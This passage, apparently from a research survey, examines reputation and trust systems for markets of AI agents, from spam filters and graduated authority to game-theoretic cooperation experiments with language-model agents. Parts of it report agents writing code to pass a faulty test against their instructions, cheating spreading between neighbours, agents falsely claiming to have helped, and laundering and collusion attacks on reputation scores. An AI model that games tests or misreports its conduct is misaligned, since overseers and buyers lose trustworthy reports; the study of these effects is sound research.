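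To calibrate a score, a buyer can group past deals by the score the seller had beforehand and count how many went well. If 140 of 200 deals in one band went well, the estimate for that band is 0.7, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With only 20 deals, the margin is about 20 points, so the true figure could be between the web-shop threshold of 0.5 and the label threshold of 0.9. To narrow the margin, a buyer would usually have to pool its records with those of other buyers. Even then, the records cover only sellers that somebody was willing to hire, and sellers that behaved well when $2 was at stake may not behave well when the stake is $2,000.

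*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) combines an agent's trust, stability and risk into a score, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and uses the score to assign the agent one of six levels of authority. The paper states that the weights and thresholds are design choices and have not been empirically calibrated.

Ramji and colleagues tested their scores against data. Their system scores a provider for a given buyer by following payments from the buyer to its existing providers, then to those providers' other customers, then to the other providers those customers pay. For 23.6% of buyers, the best version gave the top rank to the new provider they paid next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. This is strong evidence that the scores can order a list usefully. But the test measured how well the scores predict buyers' choices, and a buyer under x402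 pays before it sees the work, so the result doesn't show how often a provider with a given score does the job well.

Some gates compare trust directly with the stake instead of estimating the probability that the other party will cheat. Ramji and colleagues describe Bazaar, an older system for online marketplaces, which approves a deal only if the past trade connecting buyer and seller can carry a "flow" larger than the deal's price. If that flow is $40, Bazaar would allow a purchase of $30 and flag one of $50 as risky. This limits how much the buyer can lose through a given set of connections.

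### Filters for attention

Several working systems use trust graphs only to decide what people see. EigenKarma, which volunteers built and tried in a few online communities in 2023, treats each upvote as a small edge from the reader to the author. It computes personalised scores, so a post with a million upvotes from strangers stays out of a reader's feed if nobody in that reader's network trusts its author. A forum could use the same graph both to order posts for each reader and to give moderating rights to anyone its core team trusts. One drawback is that anybody could violate a user's privacy by opening a blank account, upvoting only that user, and seeing roughly whom they trust.

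Nobody can delete content on Freenet, an anonymous peer-to-peer network, so attackers who want to silence a discussion flood it instead. *The Freenet Web of Trust keeps communication friendly with actual anonymity* describes how automated spam ruined Frost, one of the network's older forums. Freenet responded with the Web of Trust, in which users endorse each other or mark each other as spammers, and replying to somebody without a spam mark counts as an endorsement. Each user's software adds up an author's endorsements and subtracts the spam marks, giving more weight to people closer to the user in the graph. If the total is negative, the software doesn't download the author's messages. Freenet gives scarce bandwidth as the reason, since a filter that had to read the spam first would already have used bandwidth to download it. A user's own rating of an author overrides the total.

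The article on friendly communication reports that Frost remained full of spam and insults, while anarchists, technocrats and religious zealots argued politely for a decade on two Freenet systems with trust filters. This is an advocate's impression without measurements, and people who dislike insults may have moved to the filtered systems. Still, the account suggests that a filter can work without real names or a central moderator. NLnet's *Wispwot* project, which ran from 2022 to 2024, aimed to bring the method to the fediverse, a group of linked social networks.

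FMS, one of the two filtered systems, keeps separate trust values for a person's messages and for that person's judgement of others. FMS's *Trust System* gives an example in which a user ignores the trust lists of anyone rated below 60. The user rates A at 100, B at 55 and C at 75, so B's opinion of D doesn't count. A gives D a trust value of 90 and C gives D 70, so D's value for this user is (1 × 90 + 0.75 × 70) / 1.75, or about 81. The user can still read B's messages.

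*Ostra* (Mislove, Post and colleagues, 2008) limits unwanted messages without scoring senders. It gives each trust link a credit balance that starts at 0 and can range from −3 to +3. If X wants to write to a stranger, Z, Ostra looks for a path of links such as X–Y–Z and reserves one credit on each link. It refuses the message if a link on the path has no credit left. If Z marks the message as unwanted, X owes Y a credit and Y owes Z one, so Y breaks even. If Z accepts the message or doesn't respond within a few days, Ostra releases the reserved credits.

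Debts shrink by 10% a day, so a spammer who has used up a link regains at most 0.3 credits on it per day. A spammer with ten links can therefore send about three unwanted messages a day in the long run, plus one for each unwanted message they receive. Welcome messages have no such limit. Mislove and colleagues simulated Ostra on a graph of 446,181 YouTube users. With about 1% of them sending spam, the others received an average of 0.22 unwanted messages a week.

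That protection depends on links taking effort to obtain, as Mislove and colleagues acknowledge. YouTube links didn't take effort, and agents that accept every connection request would keep giving spammers new credit. The simulation also used a single messaging pattern, taken from an office email record in which 93% of messages went to a friend or a friend's friend. Agents shopping among strangers would probably need longer paths, and credit can run out at each extra link.

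### Authority by degrees

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes graduated authority for interactions. Agents with little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong record would work with little interference. The paper treats reputation as a public history and trust as a private threshold that depends on the job, so the same record can be good enough for a web-shop text but not for a label.

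They also make permissions depend on whether somebody can undo the work, which is possible after drafting an email but not after sending it. For routine, reversible work, a score above a threshold could earn an agent standing permission. In fields such as healthcare, the agent would get access only while doing a task, and a human might have to approve it. The threshold formula supports this distinction. If the gain is $2 and the loss $1,998, the agent has to be 99.9% reliable, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 flawless jobs. Few agents will have such a record in any one kind of work, so the buyer has to limit the loss instead.

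Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that would immediately revoke an agent's access, and any access it had passed to subcontractors, if its reputation dropped suddenly. This would quickly contain a hijacked agent, but a burst of false complaints could also stop an honest agent in the middle of a job. The paper offers a framework but reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish how large a drop should trip the breaker.

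Two proposals for agents under human direction make authority easier to lose than to gain, which makes sense when a bad job costs $18 and a missed good one costs $2. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent needs both evidence of competence and a person's approval to move up a level in a skill, but the system demotes it automatically when quality falls. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) similarly lets only a human raise an agent's level. A sales agent could assess potential customers on its own but would stay at a lower level for negotiating contracts. Some actions, such as legal commitments, remain restricted whatever the agent's record.

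### When to keep a separate score for each skill

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate record, or card, for each kind of work an agent does. In their example, agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Agent β has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, 85% of which passed expert review. The job is to audit a contract that holds $10 million. An overall score would probably rank α first, while the audit cards rank β first. Even so, β may fall below a threshold for the job, because 15% of its audits failed review and a single missed flaw could cost millions.

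Keeping a separate record for each skill leaves less evidence in each record. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examines when this is worthwhile. It uses published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The agents combined different language models with different control software, and the paper sorts the tasks into seven skills by the main app involved. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743 and a success rate of 48.8%. Sending each task to the best agent for that skill raised these to 0.784 and 54.2%.

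A buyer would probably get less than this gain of 0.041. Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the best agent for each skill and to score it, so choosing by skill could not have done worse than choosing one agent for everything. With 24 tasks per skill, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so some of the "best" agents may just have been lucky. When they split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 per skill, the gain rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. On a harder set with about 48 per skill, it fell to 0.010. They attribute this to how strongly the skills were correlated, but luck would produce a similar pattern because it matters more in small samples.

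Their simulation of 12 agents and four skills is more informative because the agents' true abilities are known. One overall score was good enough when the agents were similar, and a separate score for each skill worked well when agents differed and each had a long record in every skill. When agents were specialised and there was little evidence, the best method was to borrow some evidence from related skills. With only one observation per agent and skill, borrowing reduced the average shortfall against the best possible choice from 0.176 to 0.107.

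For two related skills, the borrowing formula is

estimate = (*n*₁*o*₁ + *βn*₂*o*₂) / (*n*₁ + *βn*₂)

where *n*₁ and *o*₁ are the number of jobs and the average score in the skill that the buyer needs, *n*₂ and *o*₂ are the same for the related skill, and *β* is the weight of borrowed evidence. Take an agent with four translations into Korean averaging 0.75 and twenty into Japanese averaging 0.9. With *β* = 0.1, its estimate for Korean is (3 + 1.8) / (4 + 2), or 0.8.

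If the agent has never translated into Korean, *n*₁ is 0 and the formula reduces to *o*₂, however small *β* is. One perfect job in an easy skill then earns a perfect score in a related skill that the agent may not have. Xia and Wang call this laundering. In AppWorld, an attacker with a perfect record in note-taking and none in phone tasks got all the phone tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94 out of 1. Limiting how many easy jobs count, or lowering *β*, doesn't help as long as the limit and *β* both stay above zero.

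Xia and Wang's remedy is to allow borrowing only for agents that have done at least one job in the skill itself, which reduced the damage to zero. An attacker could get around this by doing one phone task, even badly, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking jobs to win, which gave it an estimate of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two failed phone tasks, 64 jobs were no longer enough.

A gentler fix would be to start every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as Johnson's success rate does. The first perfect note-taking job would then give a phone score of only 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and it would take 57 such jobs to reach 0.87. This makes the attack harder without shutting out everyone who lacks a direct record, though an attacker could still benefit from farming a skill that takes little enough effort. These numbers don't apply directly to translation, which Xia and Wang exclude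 because no program can reliably judge it.

### Why early leaders stay ahead

A gate that stops laundering can also stop an excellent Japanese translator from winning its first Korean job. This is the cold-start problem again, and gates make it worse by hiding newcomers from buyers.

An early lead can decide a market. Suppose two new translators each start at 0.5 under the rule with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The first buyer picks one at random and is satisfied, which raises its score to 0.67. Every later buyer picks the translator with the higher score and stays with the incumbent in a tie. The other translator gets a chance only if the incumbent's failures come to outnumber its successes. If the incumbent does good work 70% of the time, the probability of this is (0.3/0.7)², or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the second translator never gets a customer, even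 if it would do good work 95% of the time.

Ranking strengthens the effect because buyers look mostly at the top of a list, and each sale helps a seller stay there. This loop is most direct when the score counts customers. Personalised scores let different buyers have different favourites, but they don't help an agent that nobody has tried. Ramji and colleagues' system gives no rating to a provider that shares no customers with the buyer's existing providers.

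*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) argues that new AI agents will suffer from adverse selection, in which buyers who can't tell good newcomers from bad ones offer all of them less. New agents then get fewer chances to learn from real work and to prove themselves. Buyers' caution is reasonable if new identities are easy to create, since some newcomers will be agents that have cheated before under other names.

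In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), 50 language-model agents chose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 simulated days. A favourite emerged on the first day under every way of presenting information, but newcomers escaped the cold-start trap and still got customers because the favourite became crowded and expensive. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, while shuffling the list had no clear effect. Newcomers may not get the same help in software markets, because a popular translation agent, unlike a lorry, can often add capacity by running more copies of itself, so its price need not rise and push buyers towards its rivals.

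### What it costs to let newcomers in

The most direct remedy is to reserve some attention for agents without a record. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking that spreads a small share of weight over all agents, and proves that this gives every newcomer a score above zero. A positive score doesn't make an agent visible to a buyer who reads only the first ten results, though the paper calls it a guaranteed share of visibility. If 15% of the weight were split equally among 170,000 agents, each would get less than a millionth of the total. Newcomers need reserved places, such as one result in ten drawn at random. On a registry like ERC-8004, where most entries are placeholders, a random draw would usually return nothing usable unless somebody removed the empty entries first. Random draws would also reward anyone who registers many identities.

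Exploring takes few resources if it only requires attention. *A deterministic upper bound for the network load*, a proposal for Freenet's filter, would have each user follow ten random identities two steps away in the trust graph and ten further away. It estimates that this would account for about 5% of the network load.

Exploring with purchases can cost much more. A translator that does good work 95% of the time earns the Danish firm an average of $1.00 per label job. A newcomer with a 50% chance of doing good work loses it an average of $8, so giving newcomers one label job in twenty would cut the firm's average profit per job to $0.55. With web-shop texts, the same policy cuts it only from $1.80 to $1.71. Reserved exploration therefore works best with a cap on losses. Even then, each buyer would rather let another buyer try the newcomer first, because the one who does so pays for the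 experiment while all the others can read the result. A firm that needs only one translation also has little use for what it learns.

Trial jobs limit a buyer's losses, but they only show how an agent behaves when little is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent that has earned trust on ten small orders can then exploit that trust on a large one. Buyers can respond by raising an agent's order limit slowly, in line with the value of the work it has already done, but this also holds back honest newcomers.

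Chishti and colleagues suggest confining newcomers to tasks in a sealed-off environment, giving them demonstration tasks, or requiring a larger deposit, and say that the right balance still needs testing. If the translator puts up a $16 deposit that goes to the buyer after a bad label, the buyer's loss falls from $18 to $2 and the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. But the translator needs $16 to spare and has to trust whoever decides whether the label was bad.

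A newcomer can also gain entry through an existing relationship with a sponsor instead of paying. Ostra admits a new user only if a current user introduces them. With that single link, the newcomer can run up a debt of at most three credits before Ostra blocks further messages. Sponsors have reason to choose carefully because a newcomer's unwanted messages also use up credit on the sponsor's links to others. Sponsorship works much better for a large translation company, which can introduce its own new agents, than for a student who has an excellent agent but no contacts. Established members could also sell introductions.

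Freenet lets people in without a sponsor. A new user solves CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard for software, and then becomes visible to a small number of people. The user's audience grows only if some of them reply. A society of AI agents could copy the small first audience, but it would need a different entry test because its legitimate newcomers are software too.

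## Whether choosing partners by reputation sustains cooperation

In the examples so far, each translator did good work a fixed fraction of the time, and the buyer only had to find out that fraction. But an agent may behave better because it knows future customers will read its record. Biologists and game theorists have long studied whether this incentive is enough to make self-interested strangers treat each other well, mostly with a simple model called the donation game.

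Suppose an agent can spend $1 of computing to check a customs form for a stranger, which saves the stranger $5. In general, the donor pays a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. When everybody helps, an agent that is donor once and recipient once ends up $4 ahead. An agent that takes help and gives none ends up $5 ahead, so without some sanction everyone has a reason to refuse. Two agents that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each helps only when the other helped last time. Strangers that meet once need indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others.

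### How many reputations donors have to know

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that this works only if the probability *q* of knowing a recipient's reputation is greater than *c*/*b*. The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* give a short derivation. Take a population of discriminators, which help everyone except agents they know to be cheats. A discriminator that gives once and receives once earns *b* − *c*. A lone cheat gives nothing and gets help whenever the donor doesn't know its reputation, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Discriminators do better if

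*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*

For the customs form, *c*/*b* is 0.2. If donors know 30% of reputations, a cheat earns $3.50 and a discriminator earns $4. If they know only 10%, the cheat earns $4.50, so cheating spreads. In a trust graph, *q* is the share of meetings in which the donor can find an informative score for the other agent.

Meeting this condition protects cooperation that already exists, but it may not get cooperation started. A lone discriminator among cheats keeps helping strangers it knows nothing about and gets nothing back. If a share *x* of the population are discriminators and the rest are cheats, the same payoffs favour discriminators only if

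*x* > (1 − *q*)*c* / (*q*(*b* − *c*))

Discriminators have to make up more than 58% of the population when *q* is 0.3, but 25% is enough when *q* is 0.5. An agent society that begins with too many cheats can therefore stay uncooperative even if it has enough information to sustain cooperation.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated how strategies spread. Each player had an image score, which started at 0, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when it refused. Each player also had a strategy, a number *k*, and helped only recipients whose score was at least *k*. One simulation started with 100 players with random strategies. Helping took 0.1 from the helper's payoff and added 1 to the recipient's. Players had an average of 2.5 meetings per generation and left offspring in proportion to their total payoff. After 166 generations, every player had *k* = 0, which meant helping anyone whose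 score wasn't negative.

With rare mutations, cooperation rose and collapsed in endless cycles. When nearly everyone helps, players that help indiscriminately do as well as those that check reputations, so they can spread by chance. Cheats then exploit them until strict discriminators take over again. Cooperation was more robust when cheats tried to invade more often, presumably because checking remained worthwhile. Agents could go through the same cycle if their owners stopped paying for reputation checks after a long honest period. The model also assumes that a score stays with the player that earned it, which is hard to guarantee for software.

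### When refusing a cheat looks like cheating

An image score counts every refusal against the donor, even if the recipient was a cheat. In the customs form example, suppose that *q* is 0.3 and donors judge others by their latest act. An agent that refuses a known cheat saves $1. But the next time it needs help, it has a 30% chance of meeting a donor that knows about the refusal and withholds $5 of help, an expected loss of $1.50, so it does better to help the cheat. Whenever *q* exceeds *c*/*b*, an agent gains by helping cheats for the same reason that it gains by helping honest agents. If every agent follows this reasoning, nobody punishes cheats and cheating becomes profitable again.

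Mistakes cause further trouble. If a server failure stops an honest agent from helping, its score falls. Agents that refuse it lose points too, and others may then refuse them. *A tale of two defectors* shows that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors, whereas a rule called standing can. Standing is a second-order norm, which means that it takes account of the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. In its simplest form, it gives the donor a new reputation as follows:

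| | Recipient in good standing | Recipient in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | Good | Good |
| Donor refuses | Bad | Good |

A second-order norm can let an agent refuse to help a cheat without being judged a cheat itself. Some stricter second-order norms also lower the reputation of anyone who helps a cheat. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes a social norm as a pair of rules, one for how to act towards others and one for how to assess their acts. The best-known cooperative norms, called the "leading eight", produce nearly full cooperation when everybody follows them.

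Second-order norms need more information than image scoring. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know whom the donor refused and what reputation that agent had at the time. Observers also have to agree on that reputation, which is difficult with personalised scores. If D scores badly with A but well with E, A may refuse D and E will see the refusal as unjustified. A global score removes this disagreement, but somebody has to choose whose trust counts towards it.

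This problem mostly doesn't arise in current agent infrastructure, because x402 and ERC-8004 create no record when an agent turns down a deal. An agent therefore loses nothing automatically when it refuses to deal with a cheat, although the cheat can still give it a bad rating.

### Refusing help and cutting the link

In the donation game, players are paired at random, so a donor can only punish a cheat by refusing to help when they meet. Agents that choose their partners can also cut the link to a cheat, so that the two no longer meet. For example, a translator can withhold help from a known cheat by rushing the cheat's order, or cut the link by declining all further orders.

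Cutting a link looks less like cheating, because the agent hasn't accepted a deal and then let its partner down. It also limits the agent's future losses. But the agent then gets no more direct evidence about its former partner, so an honest partner that failed once can't regain its trust through better work. Cutting the link also does little harm to a cheat that can easily find new partners, unless those partners hear about its record.

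Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested link cutting with people in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data and describes the design in detail. Online participants played in groups that averaged 20 people and started with 20% of all possible links. In each round, a participant either paid 50 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or paid nothing. The choice applied to all neighbours at once, so a participant could refuse to help a cheat only by refusing to help everyone. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

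In "fluid" networks, the experimenters picked 30% of all pairs after each round and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could then cut their link, or create one if none existed. In "viscous" networks they picked 10% of pairs, and in fixed networks the links never changed. Cooperation declined in the fixed and viscous networks but remained stable in the fluid ones, where participants tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators.

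The threat of losing existing links was probably not enough on its own to deter defection. In a fluid network, a player has a 15% chance after each round to cut a given link, because only one member of a chosen pair can decide. If a neighbour always cooperated but cut the link to a defector at the first opportunity, the defector would collect an average of about 313 points before the link or the game ended, while a cooperator would earn 250 from the same link. Defectors' difficulty in attracting new partners, or retaliation by neighbours who stopped cooperating, may have offset this advantage.

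In a series of online experiments with 1,529 participants in 90 networks, *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) found that cooperation suffered when ties changed either too slowly or too quickly. When ties changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even with defectors. Software agents could reconsider every link after each transaction, far faster than people in these experiments, so the best rate for people may not suit them. The experimenters also gave participants truthful information about what others had done, whereas agents in an open society usually have to rely on reports.

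### Language-model agents that gossip and cut links

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), gave both sanctions to 20 language-model agents. In RepuNet, their system, an agent writes a short assessment of each partner after a meeting, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep its link to that partner. It can also gossip about the partner to another agent. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, updates its own assessment, and may cut a link as a result, but it can't create a link to an agent it has never met. The language model makes all of these decisions without a fixed formula.

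Ren and colleagues tested the system in three scenarios. The Prisoner's Dilemma paid both agents 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. In the second scenario, agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to save electricity, which benefited the community but inconvenienced them. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could keep or break its promise about sharing it. The table gives the average rates of cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs:

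| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Saving electricity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Recording assessments of partners made a very large difference. Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points, which is within the experiment's margin of error. Such a small effect is unsurprising among 20 agents, since each can learn about many of the others directly. In a society of many thousands, most partners would be strangers and second-hand reports would matter much more. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cutting links, because no version kept the reputations but held the network fixed.

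About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scenario was positive, and agents that others discussed more often had better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. The gossip may have been mostly positive partly because 85% of agents took part, which left more to praise than to criticise. A bias towards praise would still be a serious weakness in a trust graph. If agents rarely report bad experiences, a cheat may have few reports and so look like a newcomer.

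*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents that its designers put there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten as rational and self-interested. The altruists can't account for the whole result. The overall cooperation rate was 93%, so even if the altruists always cooperated, the self-interested agents must have cooperated 86% of the time. Without RepuNet, the same mixture of agents cooperated only 9% of the time. But the altruists may have supplied the share of cooperators that indirect reciprocity needs to get started, and nobody can guarantee such a share in a society that anyone may join.

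### Cooperation among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues told all the agents in their system, ALIGN, to maximise their own long-term earnings. ALIGN pairs agents at random for a donation game, and no pair meets twice. Agents cannot choose their partners, so they can punish a cheat only by refusing to help it. After each meeting, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

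They first worked out when cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent would ever gain by being the only one to change strategy, whatever has happened before. If agents know when the game will end, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to refuse, even if everyone sees every act. A good reputation is worthless after the last round, so donors refuse in that round. Because they will refuse then regardless of reputation, a good reputation is also worthless in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation also fails in an endless game if only the two participants see what the donor did.

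In an endless game where everyone sees every act, cooperation can be an equilibrium if *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*. The discount factor *γ* is the value an agent places on a dollar in the next round relative to a dollar now. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor that helps can expect to pay *c* now, gain *b* next round, pay *c* again, and so on, for a discounted total of (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²). A donor that refuses pays nothing now but gets no help later, so it earns 0. Helping is therefore at least as good if *γb* ≥ *c*. If donors know only a share *q* of reputations, the condition for doing at least as well as an agent that always cheats becomes *γq* ≥ *c*/*b*. With the customs form and *γ* at 0.5, donors would need to know 40% of reputations instead of 20%.

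Zhu and colleagues extend the result to public gossip, but their proof has a gap. In the proof, recipients report every refusal, and donors never help an agent with such a report against it. An agent that refuses to help a cheat would therefore lose all future help, so it would do better to help the cheat. A second-order norm would fix this by removing the penalty for justified refusals. The incentive to report truthfully is also weak. Reports don't affect the recipient's own earnings, so it has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. In practice, a translator reviewing a competitor could well gain by lying.

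Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that universal defection remains an equilibrium even with gossip. If all donors ignore reports, an agent loses money by helping strangers and gains nothing in return.

They tested eight language models in groups of nine agents, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and five runs per setting. Games lasted 36 rounds, but in the "endless" version the agents believed that play would continue indefinitely. The table shows how often donors helped. In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium only in the column for an endless game with gossip and *γ* at 0.99:

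| Model | Endless, no gossip, *γ* = 0.99 | Endless, gossip, *γ* = 0.99 | Known end, gossip, *γ* = 0.99 | Endless, gossip, *γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
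| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models. DeepSeek's reasoning mode matched the theory exactly, and o4-mini came close. GPT-4o mini helped nearly every time there was gossip, even when it would have earned more by refusing. RepuNet's main results used GPT-4o mini, so its agents may have cooperated in response to talk of reputation rather than because it earned them more. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow the incentives more closely.

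Qwen3's average had a standard error of 24 percentage points, about as large as five runs can produce, so some groups must have cooperated almost fully and others hardly at all. This fits the theory, in which universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable.

A market experiment with six sellers and six buyers more closely resembled buying a translation. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers could order a custom product, order a standard one, or refuse to buy. The effect of public reviews depended on the model. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality production from 11% to 99% and the share of custom orders from 8% to 95%. With GPT-4o mini, the share of high-quality production rose only from 0% to 13%, and buyers placed no custom orders.

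Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The others helped it less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. In another test, two colluding agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models, the other agents still earned more on average than the colluders, partly because they could compare the gossip with their own experience. This result may not hold on an open network, where an attacker could register far more than two identities and an honest newcomer would have no experience to compare with the gossip.

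Letting donors describe their own behaviour reduced cooperation more. It fell from 94% to 15% with LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi and from 69% to 0% with Qwen3, whose agents often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. DeepSeek's reasoning mode stayed at 100% and o4-mini at 94%. The collapse in three of eight models is worrying because agents that use A2A already write their own descriptions, though Zhu and colleagues treat the test as evidence of robustness.

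Another test replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. With a shared convention that 1 meant approval, cooperation recovered to 99%. Four other models still did worse with the digits than with written messages, but most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Agreeing on what a rating means seems to matter more than expressing it in words.

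### How cheating spreads between neighbours

A bad neighbour can also change how an agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 12 networks of 256 language-model agents. Each agent had six assigned neighbours and worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents' instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Over five rounds, each agent could see the code its neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

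Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap may come from the problems, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its neighbours too. But a controlled experiment suggests that neighbours also influence each other. When one of six teammates' submissions was a cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. In another experiment, 2 of 314 agents cheated when they had no earlier submissions to read.

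This gives agents a further reason to choose their neighbours carefully. It also means a trust score can become outdated when an agent's neighbours change. For example, a translator with a flawless record may deserve less trust after it starts working with cheats.

A badly designed reputation system could even steer agents towards partners that cheat. In Vaid's networks, cheating code passed a test that honest code failed, so a score based on passed tests would have ranked the agents that cheated highest. Official approval also encouraged agents to copy cheating. In smaller teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In a later experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

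Warnings helped more when they came before any cheating had been marked "accepted". In the large networks, where no submission carried that label, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Agents therefore need to share bad news early, which RepuNet's agents might not do because their gossip is mostly positive.

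Vaid did not test partner choice. The agents couldn't drop a neighbour, had no reputation scores, and worked on a programming problem instead of trading. Cutting links to cheats might contain the spread of cheating, but it could come too late if an agent has to see cheating to recognise it. A warning from a third agent could let it cut the link before that happens. Jordan and colleagues found that defection spread between people even in networks where they could change partners, though they suspect that cooperators were retaliating against defectors rather than copying them.

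Some models are also much harder to influence than gpt-5.6-luna, the only model used in the networks of 256 agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A society with a mixture of models might therefore have agents that stop cheating from spreading.

The cheating did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. In a separate experiment in which agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen cheating accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Permanently cutting off every agent that has cheated once would therefore exclude some that behave well again after their surroundings change or their memory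 is cleared.

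## What a reputation attaches to when agents can be copied, altered or replaced

In Vaid's experiments, clearing an agent's conversation changed how likely it was to cheat on the next problem. An owner can do this without telling anyone, and can just as easily install a different model, rewrite the instructions or start a thousand copies. The trust graph will still show one node with the same edges. Whether those edges help a buyer depends on what the node represents.

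### What the node could stand for

Take the translator that charges $45 and give it 500 good ratings. The ratings could belong to the cryptographic key that signs its messages, to its account on a registry, or to the language model it runs on. They could also belong to its configuration (the model together with its instructions, tools and memory) or to its principal, the firm that collects the $45. A human translator's name, skill and memory stay together. The owner of a software translator can change any one of these things and keep the rest. The table shows what happens to the 500 ratings in four awkward cases:

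| Ratings belong to | Model upgraded | Prompt changed | Agent copied 1,000 times | Account sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Kept | Kept | Shared by copies that use the key | Stay with the seller, unless the key is sold too |
| Account | Kept | Kept | Shared by copies behind the account | Pass to the buyer |
| Model | Lost | Kept | Shared, also with other firms' agents | Unaffected |
| Configuration | Lost | Lost | Shared while the copies stay identical | Kept until the buyer changes something |
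| Principal | Kept | Kept | Shared by all the firm's agents | Stay with the seller |

An agent's keys and accounts stay the same however its owner changes the software. If the owner of a translation agent with 500 good ratings switches to a model that costs a tenth as much and translates badly, the new model inherits the ratings, and A2A doesn't show the buyer the change. But most upgrades are improvements, and owners would have a reason to put off repairs if each upgrade erased all their ratings.

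Letting a reputation carry over when an agent is sold is harder to defend. In the ERC-8004 draft on Ethereum's standards site, every rating is tied to the agent's number, so whoever buys the agent's token gets its ratings. Brickken, a company that manages such identities for customers, documents a paid x402 request that irreversibly transfers an identity to a new wallet. The blockchain records these transfers, and Xiong and colleagues collected them for their study, so a careful client could discount ratings from before a sale.

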